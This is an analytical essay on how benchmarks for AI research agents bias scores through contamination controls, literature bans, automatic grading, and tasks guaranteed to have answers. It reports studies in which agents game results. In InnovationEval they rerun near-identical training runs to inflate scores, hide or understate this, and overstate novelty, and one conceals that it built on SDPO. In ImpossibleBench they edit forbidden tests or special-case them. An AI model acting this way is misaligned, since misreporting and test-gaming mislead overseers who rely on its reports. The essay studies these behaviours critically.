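Most restrictions on reading would disappear. Lyu and colleagues list their ban on web search among their controls for contamination. Wu and colleagues give no reason for their ban, but the answers to their tasks are in published papers. They allow internet access in two areas where agents may need to find or create data. ResearchGym's date limit and blocked addresses would also be unnecessary. Builders would no longer have to prefer recent papers or delete the code's history, which often shows a researcher what colleagues have already tried.

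Even if benchmarks didn't have to guard against contamination, the agent would still have no say in the question or the metric. FML-bench is good evidence for this. Zou and colleagues name no safeguard against contamination, yet they give the agent a fixed question and metric, lock the scoring code, and choose problems small enough for the baseline to finish within two hours. Avoiding contamination can't be the main reason for these features if they are just as pronounced in a benchmark without such a safeguard.

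Many of these omissions result from the need for automatic grading. Garikaparthi and colleagues say they left out theory and analysis because judging such work is subjective and often requires human experts, who are hard to find in large numbers. Zhang and colleagues rejected competitions with qualitative judging. Benchmarks also fix the question in advance for this reason, since a prewritten grading script cannot score an answer to a question the agent came up with during the task.

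Some restrictions prevent reward hacking. Lyu and colleagues limit the size of the agent's model because a larger model often scores better without any new idea. When they removed the limit, some agents beat the best human method just by making the model bigger. Tidy code is meant to make failures easier to interpret. If an agent fails because a software package is missing, the builders learn little about its ability to do research.

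Cost explains most of the limits on scale. One full run of MLS-Bench takes about 705 hours on an H100, a powerful GPU, so Lyu and colleagues also offer a 30-task version that takes about 99. When they shrink an experiment, they check that the known methods still rank in the same order as in the published results. This check is sensible, but a new method could still behave differently at full size. Lupidi and colleagues stored a set of pretrained models for agents to use, partly because the site that hosts such models limits how often users can download them. None of the stored models is newer than 2021, which an outsider might easily mistake for a precaution against contamination.

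Benchmarks omit some research for more than one reason. ResearchGym's builders chose only 5 of 1,387 papers, filtering simultaneously for public code, modest computing needs, objective scoring, variety and room for new ideas. Their account doesn't show how many papers each requirement excluded.

Still, it is fairly clear that avoiding contamination mostly takes away reading, both of papers and of old code. Automatic grading takes away the choice of question, the explanation and the judgment of the result, which seem to me much larger parts of research. In the bias formula, precautions against contamination mainly cause condition error, while automatic grading mainly causes coverage error. A builder who kept every task secret could restore access to the literature, but with automatic grading the test would still leave out research judgment.

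### From a missing activity to a wrong score

Readers can tell from a benchmark's design that it leaves out an activity, but not whether including that activity would raise or lower the scores or change which agent ranks first. Comparing benchmarks doesn't settle this, because they differ in too many ways. On ResearchGym, GPT-5 beat the baseline in 1 of 15 runs, with 12 hours per run. In *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), which has 48 tasks based on real research code, an agent using GPT-5 improved on published baselines in 33.9% of runs with 6 hours per run, and in 49.0% with more time. The difference could come from the choice of papers, the strength of the baselines, the software around the model, or something else.

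InnovatorBench's results show that the mix of tasks can affect the ranking. GPT-5 scored half as much as Claude Sonnet 4 overall and trailed it 8.97 to 30.89 at filtering data, but led 60.07 to 36.63 at building scaffolds, the software that organizes a model's work on a problem. GPT-5 would have ranked first on a test with enough scaffold tasks.

To measure the effect of an omission, researchers have to restore the missing activity and leave the rest of the test alone. Lyu and colleagues came close to doing this for decisions about how to use limited computing power. In their normal tasks on training language models, the agent gets three full-size test runs. In the modified version, it can divide the computing power of the first two among up to 20 tests, choosing the model size and amount of training data for each. This is much more like the decision real researchers face, since they try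 ideas on small models before training a large one.

Most of the agents did worse when given more freedom. Only GPT-5.4 improved, while Claude Opus 4.6 spent heavily and did worse. On these tasks, the fixed schedule had made most of the agents look better than they were, because it made a decision for them that they made badly themselves. The experiment covered only five tasks, all of one kind, so the effect could be different on other kinds.

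Lyu and colleagues also gave agents web search. The gains were generally modest, and agents could improve as much by refining their methods over more attempts.

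## Experiments on withholding literature and prior knowledge

Web search produced modest gains on MLS-Bench, but it may help more on other benchmarks, because the builders of MLS-Bench had already done much of the useful reading for the agents. Most tests that ban search give agents far less to start from, so the ban could hurt performance more.

### What a ban takes away

An agent under a literature ban can't start from the best published method, or learn that others spent months on an idea without success. It also can't check whether its own idea is new. It loses access to software documentation too unless the builders make an exception, although documentation rarely contains the answer to a research question.

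The agent keeps whatever its model learned in training, so the effect of a ban depends heavily on when the useful papers came out. If that was years before the model's training data ends, the agent can describe their methods from memory and mainly loses precision, but it loses any later papers completely.

A human expert under the same ban loses different things. The expert's knowledge is current up to the test and includes things that are never published, such as which ideas colleagues gave up on, but the expert can't look into neighboring fields. A person needs hours to read a few papers carefully and an agent needs minutes, so the human might read very little in an eight-hour test even without the ban.

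Builders usually ban literature in order to hide the answer, but banning literature and hiding the answer are different restrictions. Suppose an agent attempts the same task under three conditions. Call its score N with nothing to read, L with all the literature except the answer, and A with the answer as well. Then:

A − N = (L − N) + (A − L)

The first bracket is what the agent loses when builders ban ordinary literature, and it is part of the test's condition error. The second is the benefit of contamination, which every builder wants to exclude. ResearchGym uses a date filter to try to measure L, while a full internet block measures N. Most available experiments compare A with N, so they measure the sum of the two effects and can't show the size of either.

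### InnovationEval

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe InnovationEval, a test they ran at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They tested whether an agent could discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the model had never seen. The published method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Developers apply SDPO during post-training, after a model has learned from a large body of general text.

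Owen and Bye asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique that beat the baseline they were given, a strong existing method. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and worked in a sandbox without internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyze the results and try again until they succeeded or gave up.

Only Sol improved on the baseline, and Fable 5's technique gained nothing. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time, and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, Sol achieved 15%. The lower figure seems more useful, since a team that adopts the method would also have to accept the slower training. Sol also seems to have got its improvement by copying earlier methods that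 it had access to.

Neither agent reported its results honestly. When they struggled to make progress, both reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation, which can raise a score without improving the method. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about one and a half points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training). The transcripts show that both agents recognized that this would falsely inflate their scores. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns briefly and only for some metrics, while Sol did not mention them.

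Both write-ups also overstated the novelty of the methods. They described the mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged earlier work. The agents' own reasoning showed that they had built on existing methods, so they knew enough to give an honest account, even though the sandbox had no literature they could use to check whether their ideas were new.

### The same task with the paper in memory or in hand

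While Owen and Bye were finishing their report, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. The models showed signs of having memorized the paper's details. The sandbox still worked, but it could not remove what the models had learned in training. Owen and Bye ran them anyway, to see how much knowing the answer helped.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score. It derived its method from a partial reimplementation of SDPO and searched the starting code for the term "SDPO". Its submission did not mention SDPO or disclose that it had started from existing work. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorization. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several negative results and submitted something else. The change it presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score.

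In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, which should help even more than having memorized it because the agent can look up every detail. Neither this agent nor the agents that had memorized the paper matched the original SDPO result.

Owen and Bye conclude that executing ideas, as well as having them, remains a bottleneck. Their evidence is fairly good, because if an agent has a description of a method and still fails to match it, ignorance of the method can't be the whole reason. The literature ban also can't explain all of Fable 5's failure in the original test, because access to the single most useful paper did not close the gap.

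The comparisons between conditions are much weaker. Astra had prior knowledge of SDPO and Sol did not, but Astra is also a newer model, so its higher score could partly come from greater ability. The same goes for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5. Only the experiment with the paper's text kept the model the same and changed the information it had. The study also covers only one paper and a handful of runs, and the agents themselves found that luck can affect scores in this area. Finally, the task was to develop a new technique, which may have discouraged an agent that remembered SDPO from copying it as faithfully as it could.

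No agent in InnovationEval got the older literature without the SDPO paper. In terms of the equation above, Owen and Bye measured N and A but not L. A researcher working on this problem before SDPO existed could have read recent papers on related methods, and we don't know how much those papers would have helped Sol or Fable 5.

### Hints that contain the answer

In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) varied knowledge on a much larger scale. They used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors reduced the time from 45 minutes to under three. Each record comes with its full training script, so Zhao and colleagues could create 19 tasks in which they gave an agent one record's script and asked it to match the next record.

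The agent worked either with no hint or with one or more descriptions of what the human record-setter had changed. One description was in pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-ordinary language. Another was plain text, and the last was a miniature paper. All of them contained the answer. Zhao and colleagues then calculated how much of the human improvement the agent recovered:

Share recovered = (old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

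If the old record took ten minutes and the new one eight, an agent that got down to nine recovered half.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the improvement on average. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with hints, recovering about 40% with the pseudocode and up to 46% with all the descriptions together. Hints therefore at least doubled the share it recovered, but it still missed more than half of the improvement when given a full account of every change. These averages are more reliable than InnovationEval's because they come from 6,840 agent runs across four models.

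With the miniature paper alone, o3-mini recovered between 12% and 25%, depending on the program that organized its search for a solution. With the pseudocode alone, it recovered between 40% and 43%. Both hints describe the same change, so the gap suggests that access to papers may help an agent less than one would expect from the information in them.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Without a hint, it often left the code essentially unchanged. When given one, it attempted a complicated change, and Zhao and colleagues suspect this introduced bugs. But the same model recovered between 24% and 41% when it got all the descriptions at once.

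Zhao and colleagues also ran a small experiment with ordinary documentation. One record depended on FlexAttention, a software module that may have been too new for the models to have learned about. The researchers added text from a blog post that explained the module with examples. The share recovered fell from 10% to 6% for o3-mini and from 9% to 7% for DeepSeek-R1. This experiment comes closer than the other hints to testing general literature, although the choice of module already reveals a good part of the answer. It covered only one task and used models from early 2025 that were bad at using unfamiliar information, so it does not show that documentation harms research agents in general.

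The score without hints may also reflect prior knowledge, because competitors published many of the records before the models' training data ended. If the models had seen some of the solutions, the agents would have recovered even less on unseen records.

### When the answer makes an agent worse

Each task in InnovatorBench has an optional hint based on the original paper's solution. In the task about entropy collapse, for example, the hint gives the formula to use and names the function that the agent should change. Wu and colleagues left the hints out of the main tests, but in a separate comparison they gave Claude Sonnet 4 the hint straight after the task description.

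| Research area | Score without hint | Score with hint |
|---|---|---|
| Data construction | 25.47 | 15.21 |
| Data filtering | 30.89 | 16.87 |
| Data augmentation | 22.73 | 1.00 |
| Loss design | 12.98 | 22.65 |
| Reward design | 11.56 | 15.06 |
| Scaffold construction | 36.63 | 21.04 |
| Weighted average | 24.01 | 13.88 |

The hint helped in the two areas where the agent had to design part of a training algorithm. These are the hardest to get right by trial and error, because a slightly wrong formula can ruin a training run. The agent did worse in the other four areas, and its average score fell by about 42%.

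Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's limited coding skill. When given the hint, it tried to reproduce it rigidly and made small scripting mistakes that broke the result, whereas without the hint it chose simpler methods that it could manage. This explanation is plausible and fits DeepSeek-R1's trouble with single hints. The agent may also have stopped too early once it had followed the hint, since it worked on data construction for 1.8 hours with the hint and 3.2 hours without. But on data filtering it worked longer with the hint and still did worse, so stopping early can't fully explain the drop. The benchmark has only 20 tasks across six areas, so a couple of broken scripts could produce a drop like the one in data augmentation.

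An agent's score when given the full solution is not a reliable ceiling on what it could score with background literature. The results from InnovatorBench and DeepSeek-R1 show that an agent can score lower with the solution than without it. These agents could have ignored hints they couldn't use, but they did not. Background reading that suggests an easier method might have helped them more than a solution that was too hard to implement.

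### Agents with and without the web

A hint is a rather artificial form of literature because the builders have already picked out the one relevant document, whereas in real use an agent has to find its own reading. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy cited internet access as one of the advantages of his "autoresearch" agent when he defended it against comparisons with older automated methods (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations could also use the open web.

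In the spring of 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect let two agents compete in another branch of the NanoGPT speedrun. Competitors in this branch may change only the optimizer and related settings, and they try to reach the target accuracy in as few training steps as possible. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) covers about two weeks of work by OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7. Both agents could read papers, earlier records and other competitors' pull requests, which are proposed code changes that anyone can inspect.

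Over about 10,000 training runs, Claude Code reached 2,930 steps and Codex reached 2,950, against a human record of 2,990. Both agents did this mostly by combining and tuning existing public methods. In one round, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, so the agents could no longer just recombine what they had read. They generated many ideas, but none improved on the baseline.

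The novelty check restricted what the agents could borrow but not what they could read, so it was not a literature ban. Still, it suggests that these agents read other people's work to find ready-made parts, since they made no progress when they could not use them. A test that measures only invention would rightly score them at zero. But human competitors in the speedrun also build on each other's records, and an agent that does this well is useful to a research team.

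The agents did not always use the material they had access to. Codex rarely looked at the public code and mostly read the benchmark's history and its own notes. Neither agent reliably checked for new pull requests after a run had started. Claude Code found Contra-Muon, a method that became part of its best result, only because the agent had stopped working and the team had to restart it.

Prime Intellect gave the agents no internet access in its next experiment, partly because it suspected that they had concentrated too much on existing pull requests. The company's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs with 18 models on the same branch of the speedrun. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best human result was by then 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap to the human result. Claude Opus 5 came second with 2,920 steps, closing 53.6%.

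None of the runs without pull requests produced a fundamentally new method, which suggests that pull requests had not been crowding out original ideas. The successful ingredients all resembled methods in the literature, and almost every model found the same ones. Some agents may have worked these methods out and others may have remembered them from training, but the results don't show which. Either way, Fable 5 got most of the way to the human record without reading anything, so at least on this well-studied problem, a strong model can do well without internet access.

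GPT-5.5 ran in Codex in both experiments. It reached 2,950 steps with access to outside work and 3,234 without, a difference of 284 steps, or about 41% of the distance between the later baseline and the human record. Other differences between the experiments make it unclear how much of this gap came from access to the literature. The agent with access worked through several rounds, inherited notes from earlier runs and from Claude Code, and had occasional human help, while the best offline run lasted about a day. In its first round, before it exchanged notes with Claude Code, Codex also had access to outside work but reached only 3,296 steps. It improved later, as it accumulated methods from other people and from Claude Code.

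It would also have been hard to give the offline agents web access without giving them the answer. The 2,600-step result was in a public pull request, so an agent could have found it through an ordinary search of recent work and copied it. In a live competition like this one, builders can restore access to the older literature only by filtering by date, and such filters let some newer material through.

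### Knowing an idea and making it work

In the offline speedrun, the way models ran experiments separated the strong ones from the weak ones. According to Prime Intellect, weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run or took their own crashes as evidence that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retested rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe changed. Fable 5 improved its result by 31 steps with one late retest.

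Something similar happened to Fable 5.1 in InnovationEval. The model had probably memorized the right method, but abandoned it after several negative experiments. More literature would not have helped much at that point, because the model needed to work out whether the method or its implementation was at fault. The sparse attention researcher faced the same problem after a disappointing first run.

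"Execution" covers both writing correct code and deciding which experiment to run next, and an agent could be good at one and bad at the other. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) separates them by having the model under test design experiments and interpret the results while a fixed coding agent implements them. It has eight unpublished tasks, each with a set research problem that at least two human experts attempted. Sherburn measures how much compute a model needs to match the score of the best expert attempt. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

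At least one recent model can choose experiments as well as a specialist when someone else sets the problem and writes the code, so it is risky to treat the InnovationEval result as a general weakness in experimental judgment. This doesn't show that Fable 5 or Sol failed at InnovationEval because of bad code, since the finding comes from a different model and different tasks.

Sherburn keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Private tasks would also suit the experiment that is missing here, in which an agent attempts each task several times offline and several times with the open web. The web would contain related papers and documentation but no solutions, as long as the tasks stayed secret. The difference between the average scores would then be L − N, the effect of ordinary literature alone.

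## Tasks that are known to have an answer

In InnovationEval and the benchmark based on the NanoGPT speedrun, the agents were always looking for something that somebody had already found. A researcher with a new idea can't be sure there is anything to find, however much literature they can read.

### Why builders want a reference solution

If every agent scores zero on a task, the task may be too hard, or it may be broken, for example because the scoring script rejects correct answers. A builder with a reference solution can check by running it through the script.

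Builders who use unsolved problems can't do this. FrontierMath: Open Problems is a set of unsolved math problems, each with a program called a verifier that checks proposed answers. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the builders test the verifiers on variants of the problems with known solutions. They still had to remove two problems in July 2026 because the verifiers were not reliable enough at recognizing correct solutions, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*.

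Reference solutions also help readers interpret scores. An accuracy of 71% means little until they know that the baseline gets 65% and the best published method gets 74%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *InnoGym*, a benchmark drawn from competitions and classic optimization problems, and used public solutions to check their scoring programs. They adjusted each program until its results were consistent with the original leaderboard, and discarded the task if that failed.

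They began with 197 candidate tasks. Each had to have available data, a scoring program, a leaderboard and at least one reference solution, and be affordable to run. This left 72 tasks, including some made by splitting larger ones, and further checks reduced the set to 18. They also excluded what they call exploratory problems, for which nobody has found a workable solution, because they could not grade the answers reliably.

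### How failed projects disappear

Journals and conferences apply a similar filter before benchmark builders start looking for tasks. Suppose ten research groups each try a different idea for making training cheaper, and two of the ideas work. A builder finds the two resulting papers and makes a task from each. The other eight ideas looked just as promising at the start, but nobody published the results, and the builder would have no good answer to score against anyway. An agent that solves one of the two tasks scores 50%, although it might have solved only one of ten if every idea had become a task.

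*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls announcements of AI successes "a numerator without a denominator" because developers often don't disclose how many problems their systems tried and failed to solve. On a benchmark, the number of problems attempted is known, but if the benchmark requires reference solutions, it includes only problems that somebody has already solved.

### What the guarantee tells an agent

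Knowing that a task is feasible can help an agent even if the reference solution stays hidden. The agent can infer that a good answer exists, that it fits the budget, and that the metric will detect it.

Chess players know how valuable the first of these facts is. A player who sees a diagram captioned "White to play and win" knows that a winning move exists, though not which one, and so will seriously consider giving up the queen. In a real game, they might dismiss that idea within seconds.

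The compute budget narrows the search further. An agent with one GPU and 24 hours can ignore any approach that needs a week, since the builders normally choose problems with an answer that fits the budget. In a real project, the only good answer may need more time or hardware than the team has.

A researcher may also have to question the metric. Suppose the sparse attention researcher finds a way to stop a model from losing facts in the middle of a document, but the model's average accuracy stays the same. The researcher has to work out whether the method is useless or the metric is too coarse to show the benefit. In a test, the agent can assume that an unchanged score means it needs a better method.

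An agent can act on the guarantee that a task has an answer even if the builders never state it. The agent may recognize that it is working on a benchmark, and a model trained on many automatically graded exercises may have learned to keep trying because trying again usually worked. It is hard to say how much today's agents exploit the guarantee in this way. But even an agent that ignores it will score higher than it would if some of the questions had no answer.

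### When to give up

Suppose a research question has a good answer with probability p. If it does, each independent try finds the answer with probability q, and if it doesn't, every try fails.

After n failures, there are two possible explanations. Either an answer exists and the researcher has missed it n times, which has probability p(1−q)ⁿ, or no answer exists, which has probability 1−p. The researcher's belief that an answer exists should then be:

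Belief = p(1−q)ⁿ / [p(1−q)ⁿ + 1−p]

The chance that the next try succeeds is this belief multiplied by q. With the invented values p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, the numbers are:

| Failures so far | Belief that an answer exists | Chance that the next try succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 26% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 22% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 18% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 12% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.9% |

If a success is worth the effort of 25 tries, a try is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 4%, so the researcher should stop after three failures. On a guaranteed task, the agent remains certain that an answer exists. Each try has a 20% chance of success, so the agent should keep going until it succeeds or its budget runs out.

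The guarantee also raises the score. An agent with a 20% chance of solving an answerable task on each try succeeds within five tries on 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of guaranteed tasks. If nobody has screened the questions and only 30% have an answer, it succeeds on 0.3 × 67%, or about 20%. The guarantee multiplies the success rate by 1/p, where p is the share of unscreened questions that have an answer. That factor is about 1.1 in a field where nine questions in ten have an answer and 10 in a field where one in ten does.

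Testing agents only on questions known to have an answer can even reverse their ranking. Suppose one agent makes up to 20 tries on each question and another quits after three failures. On questions known to have an answer, the first succeeds 99% of the time and the second 49%. If each agent instead gets 1,000 tries to use on unscreened questions, and moves to a new question whenever it succeeds or quits, the first finds about 19 answers and the second about 52, because the first uses most of its tries on questions that have no answer.

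The case for quitting is weaker in real research than in this example. Starting a project takes time, and a failed attempt often shows what to change in the next one. A failure may also come from a bug, and some agents have abandoned good hypotheses too early. But a benchmark that counts only successes on tasks known to have an answer can't distinguish good judgment about when to stop from a lack of persistence.

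Testing humans on the same tasks helps somewhat. If a human expert has a 0.3 chance per try of finding an answer that exists, the expert will succeed within five tries on 83% of tasks guaranteed to have an answer, compared with the agent's 67%. On unscreened questions, the rates are 25% and 20%. The guarantee inflates both scores but leaves their ratio the same. This holds only if both make the same number of tries. If one is better at recognizing dead ends, tasks with guaranteed answers don't measure that advantage.

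### Coding tasks that cannot be solved

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied what agents do when a task has no honest answer. For *ImpossibleBench*, they took tasks from two coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version, they changed a single expected answer, for example requiring a function to return 3 where the description implied 2. In another, they kept the original test and added a second that required a different result. They told the agents to follow the description if it conflicted with the tests, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

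On tasks from SWE-bench, the collection of real bug reports, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54% of those with contradictory tests and 76% of those with one altered answer. The agents sometimes edited the tests, although the instructions forbade this, or wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the result needed to pass it. On the simpler, single-file tasks from LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with one altered answer.

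The instructions already told agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. But the setup made them complete a fixed number of turns, and after each failed submission it gave them feedback and another chance. Zhong and colleagues then gave agents a phrase they could submit to flag the task for a human and end the run. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this cut the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 fell much less.

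Much of the cheating by the two OpenAI models came from a test that had no option to answer "this can't be done". Builders of research benchmarks could add such an option with little downside, since it only slightly reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks.

The rates are out of date, as all the models are from 2025. These tasks are also much easier to recognize as impossible than a hopeless research question is. An agent can see the contradiction by comparing the description with the tests, whereas the sparse attention researcher has only a series of disappointing runs. So an agent that flags every faulty test might still spend a month on a research idea that will never work.

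### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems are closer to research, and they are contamination-proof without secrecy because no solution exists for an agent to find. Builders therefore don't have to stop agents from reading the literature. Epoch AI gives agents a web search tool for FrontierMath: Open Problems. Adamczewski and Bloom provide an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers for FrontierMath Erdős, a separate benchmark based on questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized.

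FrontierMath: Open Problems had 50 problems after an expansion in July 2026. Epoch AI estimates, from very rough guesses about each problem, that at least 10% and probably less than 40% are unsolvable. Most of the 50 ask for a concrete object, such as a polynomial with certain properties. A verifier can confirm that an object has those properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists, so an agent that correctly concludes that none exists gets no credit from the verifier. To get credit, the agent would have to produce a proof that mathematicians accept.

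Epoch AI's unsolved problems are not guaranteed to be solvable, but its selection still favors those that are. It excludes problems if mathematicians agree that no solution exists. In September 2026, it removed a problem because staff were no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the verifier. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, admits that requiring problems to be unsolved, interesting and verifiable is "somewhat unnatural".

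Agents have solved some of these problems anyway. The first was a conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019. They had failed to prove it then and in several later attempts, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. In August 2026, a team of three people and Anthropic's Claude found a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A builder who required reference solutions would have had to leave out both problems.

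FrontierMath Erdős partly restores the guarantee that a task has an answer. An agent must either prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Almost every task therefore has an answer, whether its conjecture is true or false, although a few statements might be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms. But nobody knows whether an agent can find the answer within the budget of $300 and 72 hours.

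Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models, with one attempt per conjecture. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none. All the unsuccessful attempts ran out of budget. The agents would have gained nothing by saving the money, so running out doesn't show poor judgment about stopping.

Less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets, raised the number of resolved conjectures to five. The agent resolved one conjecture in six out of six attempts and another in four out of four, but two others in only one of three. It made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, about three each, without resolving any. The chance of success per attempt evidently varies a lot between problems, unlike in the worked example, where q is fixed. So a few failures might mean that a problem is far beyond the agent, even if it has an answer.

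Together, these attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Here the humans made a real stopping decision, which was whether three more theorems justified the extra cost.

Scores are far higher on First Proof, a project whose problems mathematicians had already solved but not published. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in its second round, four AI systems together earned at least one passing grade on 7 of 10 problems. Guaranteed feasibility does not explain the whole gap between 70% and 3%, because First Proof's problems also had short proofs, human referees read the answers in ordinary language, and the 70% pools four systems. Formalizing a proof in Lean can add an enormous amount of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page AI proof that took 1.2 million lines to formalize.

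### From mathematics to machine learning

In October 2026, OpenAI released results from a much larger set of about 4,000 open problems in mathematics that an internal model had attempted. It reported solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted.

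This rate depends on both how many of the problems have an answer within reach and how good the model is at finding it. It can't be used as p for machine learning. A mathematical conjecture is usually either provable or disprovable, and both count as results, but an idea for a new training method may produce no gain. A proof also settles the question, whereas a training run gives a noisy score that might change with another random seed or a larger model. And each test of a training method can take many hours of GPU time, so a researcher can't make as many attempts. Marcus (2026) argues in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI disclosed so little about its method that nobody can tell how well it would work outside mathematics.

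The success rate could also be higher in machine learning than in mathematics. Mathematicians had usually failed to solve the problems that OpenAI used, or had at least left them open, while many machine learning questions are open only because nobody has spent a week on them.

Estimating directly how often machine learning ideas fail would require a record of everything a group tried, including ideas it dropped after an afternoon. Published papers can't provide this because, like the benchmarks, they favor ideas that worked. Every novel idea in Prime Intellect's speedrun failed, which is weak evidence of a high failure rate. But those ideas came from agents working on one heavily optimized problem, so the rate for human researchers could be much lower.

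The closest machine learning equivalents to open problems are tasks in which an agent tries to beat the best known result, as in MLS-Bench and Prime Intellect's first speedrun. Nobody could be certain beforehand that the human speedrun record could be beaten, but people had been breaking it regularly, so another improvement was quite likely.

### Researchers also choose answerable questions

Defenders of guaranteed tasks can reply that real researchers don't pick questions at random. A supervisor tries to give a doctoral student a project that will probably work, and a company won't spend thousands of GPU-hours on an idea unless small experiments look promising. If choosing well raises p to 0.8, the agent in the worked example would succeed on 54% of real questions within five tries, not far below its 67% on guaranteed ones.

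I think this is a good reply to anyone who treats real research as a lottery, but it leaves the agent with an unearned advantage. Researchers raise p by reading, running small experiments and drawing on years of experience with what fails. When a task is guaranteed to have an answer, its builders have already done this work for the agent. Adamczewski and Bloom similarly say that their own benchmark measures the ability to solve problems but not to find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says he often finds it much harder to discover the right statements to prove than to prove them.

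Another reply is that agents can score higher than a reference solution. In InnoGym, an agent's performance gain is its score minus the best known score, so a positive gain means it has beaten every known solution. Agents have also beaten the reference on some tasks in other benchmarks, such as AIRS-Bench. The builders know only that the reference score is achievable, so an agent that beats it has done so without a guarantee that a higher score was possible.

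This works best for strong agents. An agent that never reaches the reference earns all its points in the range where the builders know that improvement is possible. If the reference is hidden, even a strong agent can't tell when it has passed it, so it doesn't know when further improvement may no longer be possible.

Builders could test how well an agent judges when to stop by giving it twenty questions and one shared computing budget, and counting how many it answers. An agent that gives up on a hopeless question would have more computing time for the others. The builders wouldn't need to know in advance which questions have answers, as long as they could check the agent's answers. They could also add a few questions that certainly have no answer, for example by generating a dataset with random labels, which no model can predict better than chance on new data.

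## Experiments with invented domains and synthetic data

Task builders often keep contamination out by generating the data themselves, which lets them decide what there is to find in it. A dataset with random labels is an extreme example, because there is nothing to find. However, an agent may do badly on an invented problem only because the problem is strange, or do well on it and then fail at the real problem it stands for.

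### How builders invent a domain

The simplest method is to change one rule of a familiar domain. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) made up ThonPy, a programming language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from one instead of zero. They also asked models to add numbers in base 9, to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and to find the subject and verb of English sentences with an altered word order.

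Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, did the same with physics. They wrote each law as a tree, with variables and numbers at the tips and operations such as multiplication at the branching points, and then changed an operation or a number. For example, the force of gravity might fall with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. The units in the formula then no longer match, so they adjusted the units of the physical constant. They turned 12 real laws into 108 altered ones. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses simulated rooms with movable balls. Fourteen rooms each break one physical law, and another has normal physics for comparison.

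In machine learning, an invented domain is usually a dataset on which the agent must train a small model. One task that Zou and colleagues chose uses ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colors. The colors help a model guess the digit during training but mislead it during testing, so a model that relies on color will fail.

### From a hidden rule to a score

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, had language models invent such datasets. They started from 60 tasks based on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, and produced 912 synthetic ones. In one, an agent has to classify damage in photographs of roads.

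The original competition was about identifying animal species in photographs. The first language model kept the structure of that problem, with 23 classes of very unequal size, but changed the subject to pictures from a camera on a moving car. It added motion blur to make the task harder. It also specified a hidden rule:

Label = f(features) + noise

Here, the features include the contrast and the share of the image that consists of edges. Together they determine how severe the damage is.

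A second model wrote a program that drew 147 road images by generating a random texture and adding cracks and potholes. The images come in sequences of up to five frames, each blurrier than the last, and the blur can move a slightly damaged road into the class "intact". The program put some images into a hidden test set and ran several simple methods to see what scores were realistic.

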